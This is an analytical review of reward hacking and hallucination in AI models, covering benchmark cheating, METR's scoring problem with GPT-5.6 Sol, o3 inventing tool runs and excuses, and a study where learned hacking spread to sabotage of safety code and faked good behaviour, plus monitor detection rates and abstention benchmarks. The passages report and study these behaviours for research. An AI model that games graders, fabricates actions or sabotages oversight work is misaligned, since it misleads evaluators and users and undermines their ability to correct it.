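| Coding, no added prompt | 45.0 | 37.5 |
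| Coding, prompt against hacking | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| Computer use, neutral prompt | 24.0 | 13.3 |
| Computer use, prompt against hacking | 31.6 | 3.8 |

Mythos Preview, the newer model, hacked less than Opus 4.6 in all four conditions. It also hacked less on both kinds of task when told not to, whereas Opus 4.6 hacked more on the computer tasks when given that instruction. These are a company's measurements of its own models, and the tasks differ from those in ImpossibleBench, so the results can't be used to tell whether Mythos Preview cheats less than GPT-5 did. But they are evidence against the idea that cheating must increase as models improve.

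### When cheating spoils the measurement

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but cheating left it without a usable estimate of how capable the model was. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It is not how long the model can keep running, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out. METR estimates it from more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to an entire day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

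GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
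|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The rule for counting cheating can matter a lot. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person 16 hours, and it solves three, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, which puts its time horizon below 16 hours, and 70% if cheating counts as success, which puts the horizon above 16 hours. Discarding the four attempts gives a rate of 50% and a horizon of exactly 16 hours, but based on only six attempts. When a model passes most of even the longest tasks, the data don't show where its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimated horizon can be far longer than any task in the test.

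METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model could not have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. To judge the model's ability, METR fell back on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models in software and research. (OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

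Transformer notes that, under METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But that ranking reflects both ability and honesty, because a capable model that often cheats can score below a weaker one that doesn't.

A model's attention to its grader can extend well beyond the task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answer keys.

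### Actions that never happened

A model can also mislead a grader or a user by reporting work it has not done. Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues at Transluce documented this in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (April 2025). They tested o3 without a tool for running code, and human testers noticed that it claimed to have run code anyway. The team then had other AI models hold many conversations with o3 to draw out the behaviour, and used software to search the transcripts for similar false claims.

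When a user asked o3 for a random prime number, the model gave one that it said it had generated and tested in Python. The user pointed out that the number was not prime. o3 then said it had miscopied the result, and later that it could not recover the original because it had closed the Python session. In another conversation, o3 claimed to have run a calculation on a 2021 MacBook Pro outside ChatGPT.

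Users reported similar inventions after the model's release. Mowshowitz (2025), in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, collected several. One user who wanted to know where to get oatmeal learned that o3 had supposedly made multiple phone calls to a café within eight seconds. Another found that it had added something he had never done to a draft email in his name. These anecdotes don't give a rate, and Transluce's conversations don't either, because the team was searching for the behaviour. (How often o3 gave false answers to factual questions is a separate measurement.)

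Transluce offered several hypotheses. Some apply to any language model, such as a tendency to invent plausible text or to go along with a user's assumption that it can run code. Others are specific to reasoning models:

- Reward for correct final answers may encourage a model to guess, and nothing in that reward penalises a false account of how it got the answer.
- A model that imagines running code, step by step, may get more training problems right. It could then describe the imagined run as a real one.
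- OpenAI's system removed the chain of thought from earlier turns of a conversation. When a user asked how o3 had got a result, the model no longer had its own reasoning to consult and had to make up an explanation.
- The model may have had a code tool in training but not in the test, and carried on as if the tool were there.

The missing chain of thought could explain the excuses about the prime number, but not the original claim to have used Python. The missing tool is a better explanation for the Python claim than for the laptop or the phone calls.

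Lambert's guess, mentioned earlier, explains fake tool calls by the same mechanism as the hard-coding example. If the grader rewarded a few of them as real, the model would soon learn to make more. He also suspected that OpenAI had used softer graders, such as another language model, alongside exact checks of maths and code. If he is right, the fault should be fairly easy to fix, because the system that runs the tools records every real call. Interconnects proposes using that record in training.

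This explanation is incomplete, because Transluce also found that OpenAI's reasoning models in general, not only o3, falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than its GPT chat models did. Lambert describes the earlier reasoning models as trained mainly to get maths and code right, so fake tool calls are a less natural explanation for their behaviour.

A commenter on Mowshowitz's post suggested that some of o3's inventions came from imitating the people who wrote its pretraining text, rather than from reward hacking. For example, o3 said that it had spent a weekend reading a document. A person given the same task might have said this truthfully, but coming from o3 it was too obviously false to deceive anyone and gained the model nothing. In the commenter's view, OpenAI had either done too little of the later training that discourages such imitation or partly undone it with reinforcement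 learning.

Nobody has confirmed any of these explanations. Telling them apart would require the grader's records and checkpoints from before and after tool training, which OpenAI has not released. The problem did not end with o3. R&D World reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 that the model sometimes fabricated research results, though the cause may be different in a model released more than a year after o3.

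### Does learned hacking spread?

A model that learns to cheat on coding tests might learn only that, or it might learn something more general about how to behave. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a pretrained model about several ways of hacking, either by training it on documents describing them or by mentioning them in the prompt. One hack was to end a program early with an exit code that the grader counts as success. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because these hacks worked on them.

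The model learned to hack, as expected. As it hacked more, it also behaved worse in evaluations unrelated to passing coding tests, although the researchers had not trained it to do so. It reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and pretended to be better behaved than it was. When the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, including code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of attempts.

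Ordinary safety training with human feedback only partly repaired the damage. The model behaved well in conversations that resembled that training but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks. Preventing the hacking worked better, as did making the safety training more varied by extending it beyond chat.

For the remaining method, inoculation prompting, MacDiarmid and colleagues added a line to the training prompt that presented hacking as acceptable in that setting. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but its bad behaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns from its pretraining text to associate cheating with other kinds of misconduct, so training it to cheat also strengthens those, and that presenting the cheating as acceptable weakens this association.

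Because the researchers changed the training themselves, this is good evidence of cause, but it does not show how often such spreading happens in practice. They deliberately taught the model the hacks and chose tasks vulnerable to them, whereas a developer would normally try to remove such tasks. The result is also unexpected given the wider question of narrowness, because the model had learned a narrow trick and the harm came from how widely it generalised.

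Hacking is hard to prevent if developers rely on another model to detect it. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, language models acting as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short programming puzzles, but only 42% to 65% on the more complex repair tasks. One monitor accepted the claim that a program preserved compatibility with older versions, when the program did the opposite of what the task had asked. A penalty based on such a monitor would discourage the cheating it catches and leave the rest rewarded, which could teach a model to cheat less visibly. METR therefore suggests using a monitor to find the flaw in the scoring code and fixing it, instead of punishing the model for exploiting it.

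## Do frontier reasoning models hallucinate more than other models?

The belief that frontier reasoning models hallucinate more than other models comes in large part from OpenAI's April 2025 system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI, 2025). The card reported scores on PersonQA, a set of questions about people that can be answered from publicly available facts. OpenAI's new flagship, o3, had a hallucination rate of 33%, about twice the 16% of its predecessor, the reasoning model o1. The rate for o4-mini was 48%.

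The comparison shows that the two newer models gave more false answers than o1. How many more depends on the rate's denominator, which the card doesn't state. All three are reasoning models, so the comparison can't show that reasoning models hallucinate more than ordinary chat models.

### What to divide by

The PersonQA figures make more sense as shares of all questions, with abstentions making up the rest. The card describes accuracy as measured on attempted answers only, but then a model's accuracy and hallucination rate would add up to 100%, since every attempt is either right or wrong. For o1 they add up to 63%.

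OpenAI's results on SimpleQA, the set of questions about little-known facts, support this reading. According to the card, o4-mini answered 20% of the questions correctly and 79% incorrectly, which leaves 1% unanswered. OpenAI later published the same 1% abstention rate for o4-mini on this test.

If the PersonQA figures are shares of all questions, they also give the rate on two other denominators.

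| PersonQA (%) | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, share of all questions | 47 | 59 | 36 |
| Wrong answers, share of all questions | 16 | 33 | 48 |
| Wrong answers, share of questions attempted | 25 | 36 | 57 |
| Wrong answers, share of questions not answered correctly | 30 | 80 | 75 |

The first of the three error rates matters to someone who asks a model many questions and uses every answer. The second matters more to someone deciding whether to believe a particular answer. The third measures how often a model that fails to give the right answer gives a false one instead of declining to answer. o3 was the worst of the three models on this third measure, although o4-mini did worse on the other two.

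o1 did best on all three measures, so o3 hallucinated more than o1 whichever denominator is used. The size of the gap varies, though. o3's rate was 1.4 times o1's as a share of attempts and 2.7 times as a share of questions not answered correctly.

Much of the difference comes from o3 attempting more of the questions, 92% compared with o1's 63%. For every hundred questions, o3 got 12 more right than o1 and 17 more wrong. About 41% of its net extra answers were therefore right, compared with 75% of o1's answers. OpenAI similarly says that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", both true and false, but adds that the cause needs more research.

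A model with o1's knowledge that answered when it was less sure would produce this kind of result. The totals can't show whether this happened, because o3 may also have got some questions wrong that o1 got right.

The value of the extra attempts depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a model should answer only when it is more likely than not to be right. Fewer than half of the extra attempts were right, so the surplus of right answers over wrong ones fell from 31 per hundred questions to 26. The same attempts raised the score by 12 points on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

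On SimpleQA, the gap between o1 and o3 was much smaller. o3 answered almost every question and got 49% right and 51% wrong, while o1 declined to answer 9% and got 47% right and 44% wrong. On its own, this result is weak evidence that hallucination was getting worse.

### Two small models with nearly equal accuracy

Five months later, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compared o4-mini with GPT-5-thinking-mini, a small reasoning model from the next generation. Both sets of figures are shares of all SimpleQA questions.

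| SimpleQA (%) | o4-mini | GPT-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24 | 22 |
| Wrong | 75 | 26 |
| Declined | 1 | 52 |

(OpenAI's April card gave o4-mini 20% right, so the company had probably run the test again.)

GPT-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the questions. Per hundred questions, it got 49 fewer wrong than o4-mini and only 2 fewer right. If it had o4-mini's knowledge and had declined questions at random, it would have lost about half of the right answers. It seems to have mostly declined questions it would have got wrong, although its knowledge may also have differed from o4-mini's. Of the answers it did give, 54% were still false, compared with 76% for o4-mini.

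A ranking by accuracy would put o4-mini first. OpenAI uses the example to argue that training and evaluation reward guessing, a theory that needs to be examined separately. Both models are reasoning models, yet one gave almost three times as many false answers as the other. Training a small model to reason evidently need not give it a high rate of false answers.

### A benchmark that penalises guessing

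*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models decline to answer a question rather than get it wrong. The benchmark, built by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. A separate language model grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. A correct answer adds a point, an incorrect answer subtracts one, and the other two grades count as zero. The net score ranges from −100 to 100.

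The benchmark's hallucination rate uses the third denominator in the PersonQA table. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the current version, defines it as incorrect answers divided by all responses that are not correct. If h is this rate and a is accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is

w = h × (1 − a),

and its net score is 100 × (a − w). Any two of accuracy, rate and net score therefore determine the third.

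Journalists sometimes use the wrong denominator for the hallucination rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes the rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers, then gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Those can't both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions that Gemini 3 Pro didn't answer correctly, so it answered 0.88 × 0.46, or about 40%, of all questions wrongly. That fits its published net score of 13.

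The rate can also rise because a model has learned more. A model that gets 40 of 100 questions right, gets 30 wrong and declines 30 has a rate of 50%. If it learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, its rate rises to 75%, because the same 30 errors are now a share of the 40 questions it doesn't get right, instead of 60.

A very low hallucination rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is useful, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. On version 1, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model without reasoning. When it didn't give the correct answer, it almost always declined or answered only in part. A model that small probably knows few of the answers.

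### The record of frontier models

When the benchmark came out in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero, meaning they gave barely more correct answers than incorrect ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) ranked Claude 4.1 Opus first because of its low hallucination rate, while models from OpenAI and xAI did well mainly because of their accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro then took the lead, and The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero.

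The table continues the record from there and includes only reasoning models. Rates marked "about" are calculated from published accuracies and net scores, and the others come from Artificial Analysis. The net scores for the first two rows come from *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards*.

| Model and effort setting | Date and version | Right (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Wrong, share of all questions (%) |
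|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Spring 2026, v1 | 55 | about 49 | about 22 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | Spring 2026, v1 | 57 | about 86 | about 37 |
| Claude Opus 5, max | August 2026, v1 | 61 | about 62 | about 24 |
| Claude Fable 5, max | August 2026, v1 | 65 | about 63 | about 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | September 2026, v1 | not stated | 92 | unknown |
| GPT-6 Astra, max | September 2026, v1 | 4 points above Sol | 51 | unknown |
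| Gemini 4 Argon, high | November 2026, v1.1 | under 50 | 4 | 2 to 4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | November 2026, v1.1 | about 59 | 11 | about 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | November 2026, v1.1 | 66 at most | about 53 at most | about 18 at most |
| Claude Fable 5.1, max | November 2026, v1.1 | 68 | about 69 | about 22 |

The limits for Argon and Opus 5.5 follow from the rankings. Argon's net score was not among the top three, so it was at most 46. With a rate of 4%, its accuracy was therefore below 50%. Opus 5.5 had the third-highest accuracy, 66%, at a lower effort setting, so its accuracy at maximum effort can't have been above 66%.

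According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. Dropping questions that a model answered correctly would lower its accuracy without affecting its hallucination rate, because that rate is calculated only over questions the model did not answer correctly. The new and corrected questions could move the rate in either direction.

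Artificial Analysis (2026) also changed the model that grades the answers, replacing Gemini 3 Flash Preview with GPT-5.6 Luna on 6 August 2026. This may explain why sources differ on Claude Opus 5. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* both give it a rate of 50%, but Artificial Analysis' August figures imply about 62%, or about 58% at the lowest after allowing for rounding. Press figures from Argon's launch on 30 September may also differ from those in the table, because version 1.1 came out in October.

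Even with these reservations, the differences are far too large to come from grading or question selection alone. Rates for frontier reasoning models range from 4% to 92%, and they have changed differently at the three main developers. Google's fell from 88% for Gemini 3 Pro to about half for its successor, then to 11% and 4%. OpenAI's stayed high for two releases, then fell to 51% with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's rose. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports a rate for Opus 5 that is 14 points higher than its predecessor's, and The Decoder attributes the rise to the model answering more often when it is uncertain.

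The change at OpenAI is particularly informative because it involved no loss of accuracy. *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Astra's accuracy was 4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol's at the same effort setting. Whatever Sol's accuracy was, the share of all questions answered wrongly must have fallen by at least 45%.

GPT-5.5 improved in a different way. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) reports a gain of 14 points on AA-Omniscience, but when the model didn't answer correctly, it still gave a wrong answer about 86% of the time instead of declining to answer. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* says that it recalls more facts than its peers but declines to answer less often. A better net score therefore doesn't guarantee that a model has become more likely to decline when it lacks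 the answer.

The rate also exaggerates some differences between companies' models. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5 both answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, but the rate is 49% for Gemini and 63% for Fable 5. The rate divides wrong answers by all questions not answered correctly, and Fable 5 had fewer of those because its share of correct answers was ten percentage points higher.

In a hundred questions, Claude Fable 5.1 gets about 9 more right than Gemini 4 Carbon and about 17 more wrong, so about 35% of its net extra answers are right. On PersonQA, o3 likewise gave more right and more wrong answers than o1, though at a lower level of knowledge. A researcher who checks every answer might prefer Fable 5.1, but someone who can't check would be better off with Carbon.

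### Long answers with citations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested models in longer conversations about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and code. Each conversation began with one of 950 written questions, and another language model then played the user and asked two follow-up questions. The tested model had to cite a source for its factual claims.

Outside coding, the hallucination rate is the share of sampled claims that were hallucinated. For each model and subject, the researchers took 100 conversations and sampled up to five claims from each of the three answers, up to 1,500 in total. An automated judge searched for each cited source and read the full text where it could. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source didn't exist or didn't support it. For coding, the rate is the share of whole responses, 600 per model, and a response counted as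 hallucinated if it contained at least one invented package, import or function call.

One of the paper's examples shows how strict the test is. A model claimed that SimpleQA includes time-sensitive knowledge and cited the correct paper. The claim still counted as a hallucination because the cited paper requires answers that don't change over time.

Even the best models did badly. Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% across the four subjects and GPT-5.2 with thinking averaged 53.8%. With search, the rates fell to 30.2% and 38.2%. Search mostly solved the problem of sources that don't exist. On research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of its claims still said something that the source did not support. For GPT-5.2 with thinking, that second figure was 51.6%. (Models often couldn't open the papers, which were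 mainly available as PDFs.)

Search didn't always help. With it, Opus 4.5's hallucination rate in coding rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, and the rate in legal cases for GPT-5.2 with thinking rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. Search helps far more on short questions. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5-thinking with web search answers 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly, close to the ceiling for a benchmark in which an estimated 3% of the questions contain errors. Anyone who quotes a hallucination rate should therefore say whether the model could search.

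These rates are much higher than people would see in ordinary use, because Fan and colleagues chose obscure topics and demanded citations. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from ten answers, it agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time on whether the reference was right and 87.9% of the time on whether the reference supported the claim. The two humans agreed with each other on support 92.5% of the time. Differences of a few points between models could therefore partly reflect how the judge scores different styles of answer.

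In legal cases, error rates rose from one turn of the conversation to the next, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer appeared again in later ones. In coding, error rates fell over the conversation because users' requests became narrower.

### The same model with thinking on and off

*HalluHard* includes the comparison that the PersonQA table lacks, between versions of a model that reason before answering and versions that don't.

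| Average hallucination rate without search (%) | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 53.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.8 | 76.8 |

Thinking lowered the average hallucination rate for both OpenAI models and made little difference to DeepSeek's. But GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on medical guidelines with thinking, and DeepSeek's rate in coding rose from 67.8% to 74.6% while its other three rates fell a little. These results show no general increase in hallucination when a model reasons first.

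More reasoning did not reliably lower hallucination rates further. On legal cases, GPT-5.2's rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% with low effort, 33.5% with medium and 25.7% with high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% across its three settings.

The number of false statements can grow even when the rate is stable, because models write more when they reason for longer. For Opus 4.5, the number of claims in the sample rose from 1,184 at low effort to 1,454 at high effort. At the reported rates, false claims rose from about 547 to about 651, even though the rate fell by more than a percentage point. Someone reading a whole answer would see more errors, along with more correct information.

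Fan and colleagues also asked the models 350 short questions to test whether thinking affects their willingness to say that they don't know. Some questions were about papers and artworks that don't exist, and others were about real but obscure ones. The models were more likely to guess about the obscure items than the invented ones, perhaps because they had seen traces of them in training. GPT-5.2 declined to answer more often with thinking than without, especially on obscure facts, while the DeepSeek models tended to decline less often with thinking.

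A test of a different kind of hallucination had similar results. *HalluWorld* (2026) uses artificial worlds whose true state the researchers know, so there is no dispute about which statements are false. On its twelve hardest grid-world conditions, Claude Opus 4.6 hallucinated 17.8% of the time with thinking and 19.5% without it. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were 17.9% and 20.0%. These differences are small, and in some conditions the rate was higher with thinking.

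In that test, o3 had the lowest average, 15.5%, even though its PersonQA score had caused the alarm. PersonQA depends on information about people learned in training, while a grid world supplies the relevant facts. A model can evidently be prone to false answers in one setting and give comparatively few in the other, so a single hallucination rate describes it poorly.

### Why released models can't settle the question

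Turning thinking off doesn't undo the training. GPT-5.2 without reasoning and DeepSeek-V3.2 in chat mode had already been trained to reason. If reinforcement learning had made a model more inclined to guess, it might guess more in both modes, and comparing the two modes would miss the effect. The comparison does measure whether writing a chain of thought before an answer makes that answer more or less accurate.

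Comparisons between separate models are hard to interpret because the models differ in too many ways at once, including size. In *HalluHard*, the average hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5-nano, 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5. The gap between the smallest and largest is about twice the gap between GPT-5 with and without thinking. OpenAI likewise expected o4-mini to do worse than o1 and o3 on PersonQA because smaller models know less. A small reasoning model would probably hallucinate more than a large chat model even if its reasoning training had done no harm.

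Developers also train models when to decline a question, but rarely publish enough to show how. That training could explain most of the difference between GPT-5-thinking-mini and o4-mini, or between Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparing the models in either pair doesn't reveal the effect of reasoning training, because all four had it.

Published benchmarks can also influence the models they measure. Under the weights in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the Intelligence Index, and one minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5%. A developer that lowered its model's hallucination rate by 40 percentage points without losing accuracy would gain 2 points on the index. The leading models are often only a few points apart, so developers have an incentive to lower this rate, although none has said that it trains for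 this purpose.

Artificial Analysis guards against memorisation by keeping most of its questions private. Across 86 models at the launch of version 1.1, net scores on the public and private questions correlated at 0.991 and differed by only 0.2 points on average. A later gap would suggest that models had learned the public questions. This safeguard wouldn't detect a developer training a model to decline more short factual questions in general, because that requires no access to the test. Such training would still help people who ask short questions.

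It might help less when people ask for long, referenced answers. *HalluHard* (Fan et al., February 2026) found that models declined to answer far more often on its short questions than in open-ended conversation, where they seldom admitted a gap in their knowledge. The paper predates GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. Argon's rate of 4% is good evidence that it seldom guesses when asked for an isolated fact, but a model with that habit can still misreport a source in a legal memo.

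## Does reinforcement learning itself raise hallucination?

Several groups have trained open models with reinforcement learning (RL) and compared them with the same models before that training. Their results consistently show that RL on solvable maths problems makes a model less likely to decline a question that has no answer. The results don't establish that RL makes a model wrong more often about ordinary facts, and some of the evidence suggests that it makes such errors less frequent.

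### Training on problems that always have an answer

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four open models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They used PPO, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. In the ordinary version, every problem had an answer, so "I don't know" could never earn a reward.

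To test the models on maths problems that look ordinary but have no answer, the researchers had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite competition problems in one of five ways: deleting a fact the solution needs, making such a fact vague, adding an impossible condition, asking about something not in the problem, or removing the question. o3-mini could choose the change that suited each problem, or leave the problem alone.

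In one of the original problems, someone writes the whole numbers from 1 upwards on a blackboard, stops at some point and erases one number. The remaining numbers average 35 7/17. Only the numbers from 1 to 69 fit, so the erased number must be 7. The rewritten problem no longer says that the numbers start at 1, so they could run from 1 to 69 with 7 erased, or from 27 to 44 with 37 erased, and the problem has no single answer. A model trained with ordinary RL assumed for no reason that there were 18 numbers and answered 37.

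Two of the researchers checked 300 of o3-mini's rewritten problems and judged about 87% sound. The tests used 246 rewritten problems that people had verified, 600 unanswerable word problems from the human-labelled UMWP collection, and 1,032 factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are located. The team prompted the model to write "I don't know" in a box if it didn't know the answer.

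All four models refused less often after RL on all three tests. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of the UMWP problems before RL and 8% afterwards. But even before RL, no model refused more than about a fifth of the questions, averaged over the three tests.

The scoring may exaggerate the drop in refusals. Shi and colleagues counted a refusal only if the model put the exact words "I don't know" in the answer box. A model that left the box empty and explained in its own words that the problem lacked information would count as having failed to refuse. RL had rewarded the models for putting a mathematical answer in the box, so some of the drop could reflect a change in how they formatted their responses.

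### Adding unanswerable problems to the training data

Shi and colleagues also repeated the training with 10% of the problems replaced by unanswerable versions. On those problems, only "I don't know" earned a reward.

| Refusals on unanswerable questions (%) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMWP, ordinary RL | 1 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
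| UMWP, RL with 10% unanswerable | 81 | 85 | 4 | 79 |
| Rewritten competition problems, ordinary RL | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rewritten competition problems, RL with 10% unanswerable | 73 | 90 | 1 | 75 |
| Factual questions, ordinary RL | 1 | 9 | 16 | 1 |
| Factual questions, RL with 10% unanswerable | 94 | 99 | 35 | 70 |

RL with only solvable problems nearly eliminated refusals in most of the models, while RL with some unanswerable problems made refusals common. Because the two runs used the same algorithm and starting models, this is strong evidence that the loss of refusals comes from what the training data rewards, and that RL can just as well teach a model to refuse.

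The loss of accuracy was mostly small. Across the four models and five tests of solvable maths problems, accuracy fell by more than five percentage points in only three of the twenty comparisons, all on a 2023 competition with just 40 problems. The loss was larger when unanswerable problems made up more of the training data. When they made up half of it, Llama's average accuracy on solvable problems was about 25%, compared with 36% when there were none.

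The remedy barely increased the smallest model's refusals in maths. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B needed a share of 30% before its average refusal rate rose to about 90%. A share of 10% therefore can't be recommended for every model, and a developer would have to find the right share for each one.

The results on factual questions are the most surprising, since all the unanswerable training problems were mathematical. Shi and colleagues interpret them as evidence that the models learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge. But the factual test contained only questions without answers, and the tests of accuracy contained only maths. A model that had learned to say "I don't know" to anything that wasn't a maths problem would have scored just as well. Testing the same models on factual questions that do have answers would show whether they had learned to recognise which questions they can't answer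 or had just started declining more of them.

### Abstention at each stage of training

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect in *AbstentionBench*, using a much broader set of questions and a looser definition of abstention. They combined 20 datasets containing over 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some rest on a false premise, call for an opinion or concern something nobody knows. Others leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when the question is how much of a drug to give it at 5 mg per kilogram.

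The main measure was recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. A second language model judged the responses and counted any suitable expression of doubt as abstention, including a caveat or a request for clarification. Its judgments agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

The best-known result from this benchmark is that reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. That figure comes from two models: s1.1, which is built on Qwen2.5 32B, and a version of Llama 3.3 70B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Both learned to reason through SFT on long chains of thought, so the figure is evidence about imitation rather than RL.

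The evidence about RL comes from *Tulu 3*, whose developers published a checkpoint after each stage of training. Kirichenko and colleagues tested the model after SFT, after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and after RLVR on maths and instructions that a program can check. For most kinds of question, abstention recall improved during the first two stages and declined after RLVR. The researchers report consistent results for the 70-billion-parameter version, which makes this the largest before-and-after comparison of RL and abstention discussed here.

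SFT also did harm. Abstention on questions with a missing detail fell sharply during this stage, possibly because the SFT data contained few such questions. A developer who looked only at the finished model could easily blame RL for a problem that SFT had introduced.

The models often seem to notice the problem and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found reasoning models expressing doubt in their chains of thought before giving a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, a 2025 paper, concludes that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. If so, training has changed how the models respond to uncertainty more than their ability to detect it.

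Doubt in a chain of thought is an unreliable signal, however, because these models also express doubt about problems they can solve. When the judge saw the chains as well as the final answers, it counted more abstentions, but a larger share of those abstentions were on answerable questions. This was a particular problem for s1.1, which its developers had trained to write "Wait" and criticise its own work at length.

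A system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall for both reasoning and ordinary models. Kirichenko and colleagues consider the prompt useful in practice but doubt that it enables a model to reason about uncertainty.

### Tools that don't exist

A model should also refuse to answer when it lacks the tool a task requires. Transluce found that o3 claimed to have run Python code when it had no means of doing so, but nobody outside OpenAI could check whether RL had caused this. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) studied a similar failure in models they could train themselves.

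The researchers chose 296 tools and, for each, wrote a request that a model could fulfil only by using that tool, such as a request for the current time in Park Forest Village. In one test, the model had no tools. In the other, it had a single irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. A second language model judged whether each response invented a tool or misused the irrelevant one. The hallucination rate is the share of responses judged to have done either.

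The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on tasks that required tools, using the same data, reward function and settings for both. One version had to write out its reasoning before calling a tool, and the other called tools directly.

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Hallucination rate, no tools (%) | Hallucination rate, irrelevant tool (%) | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
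| Before RL | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| After RL without reasoning | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
| After RL with reasoning | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with the reasoning step, not with RL in general. The last column suggests another explanation, because the version that reasoned also learned much more in training. Its reward rose by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the version that didn't reason. A model that has learned more thoroughly to call tools might call them more often when it shouldn't, whether or not it reasons first. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to compare the versions when both earned the same reward, as Shenfeld and colleagues did when they compared forgetting after SFT and RL.

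General damage to the model can't explain why it made up more tools. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction-following, fell only from 62.4% to 59.8%, and its score on an independent test of using existing tools rose from 13.6% to 23.5%.

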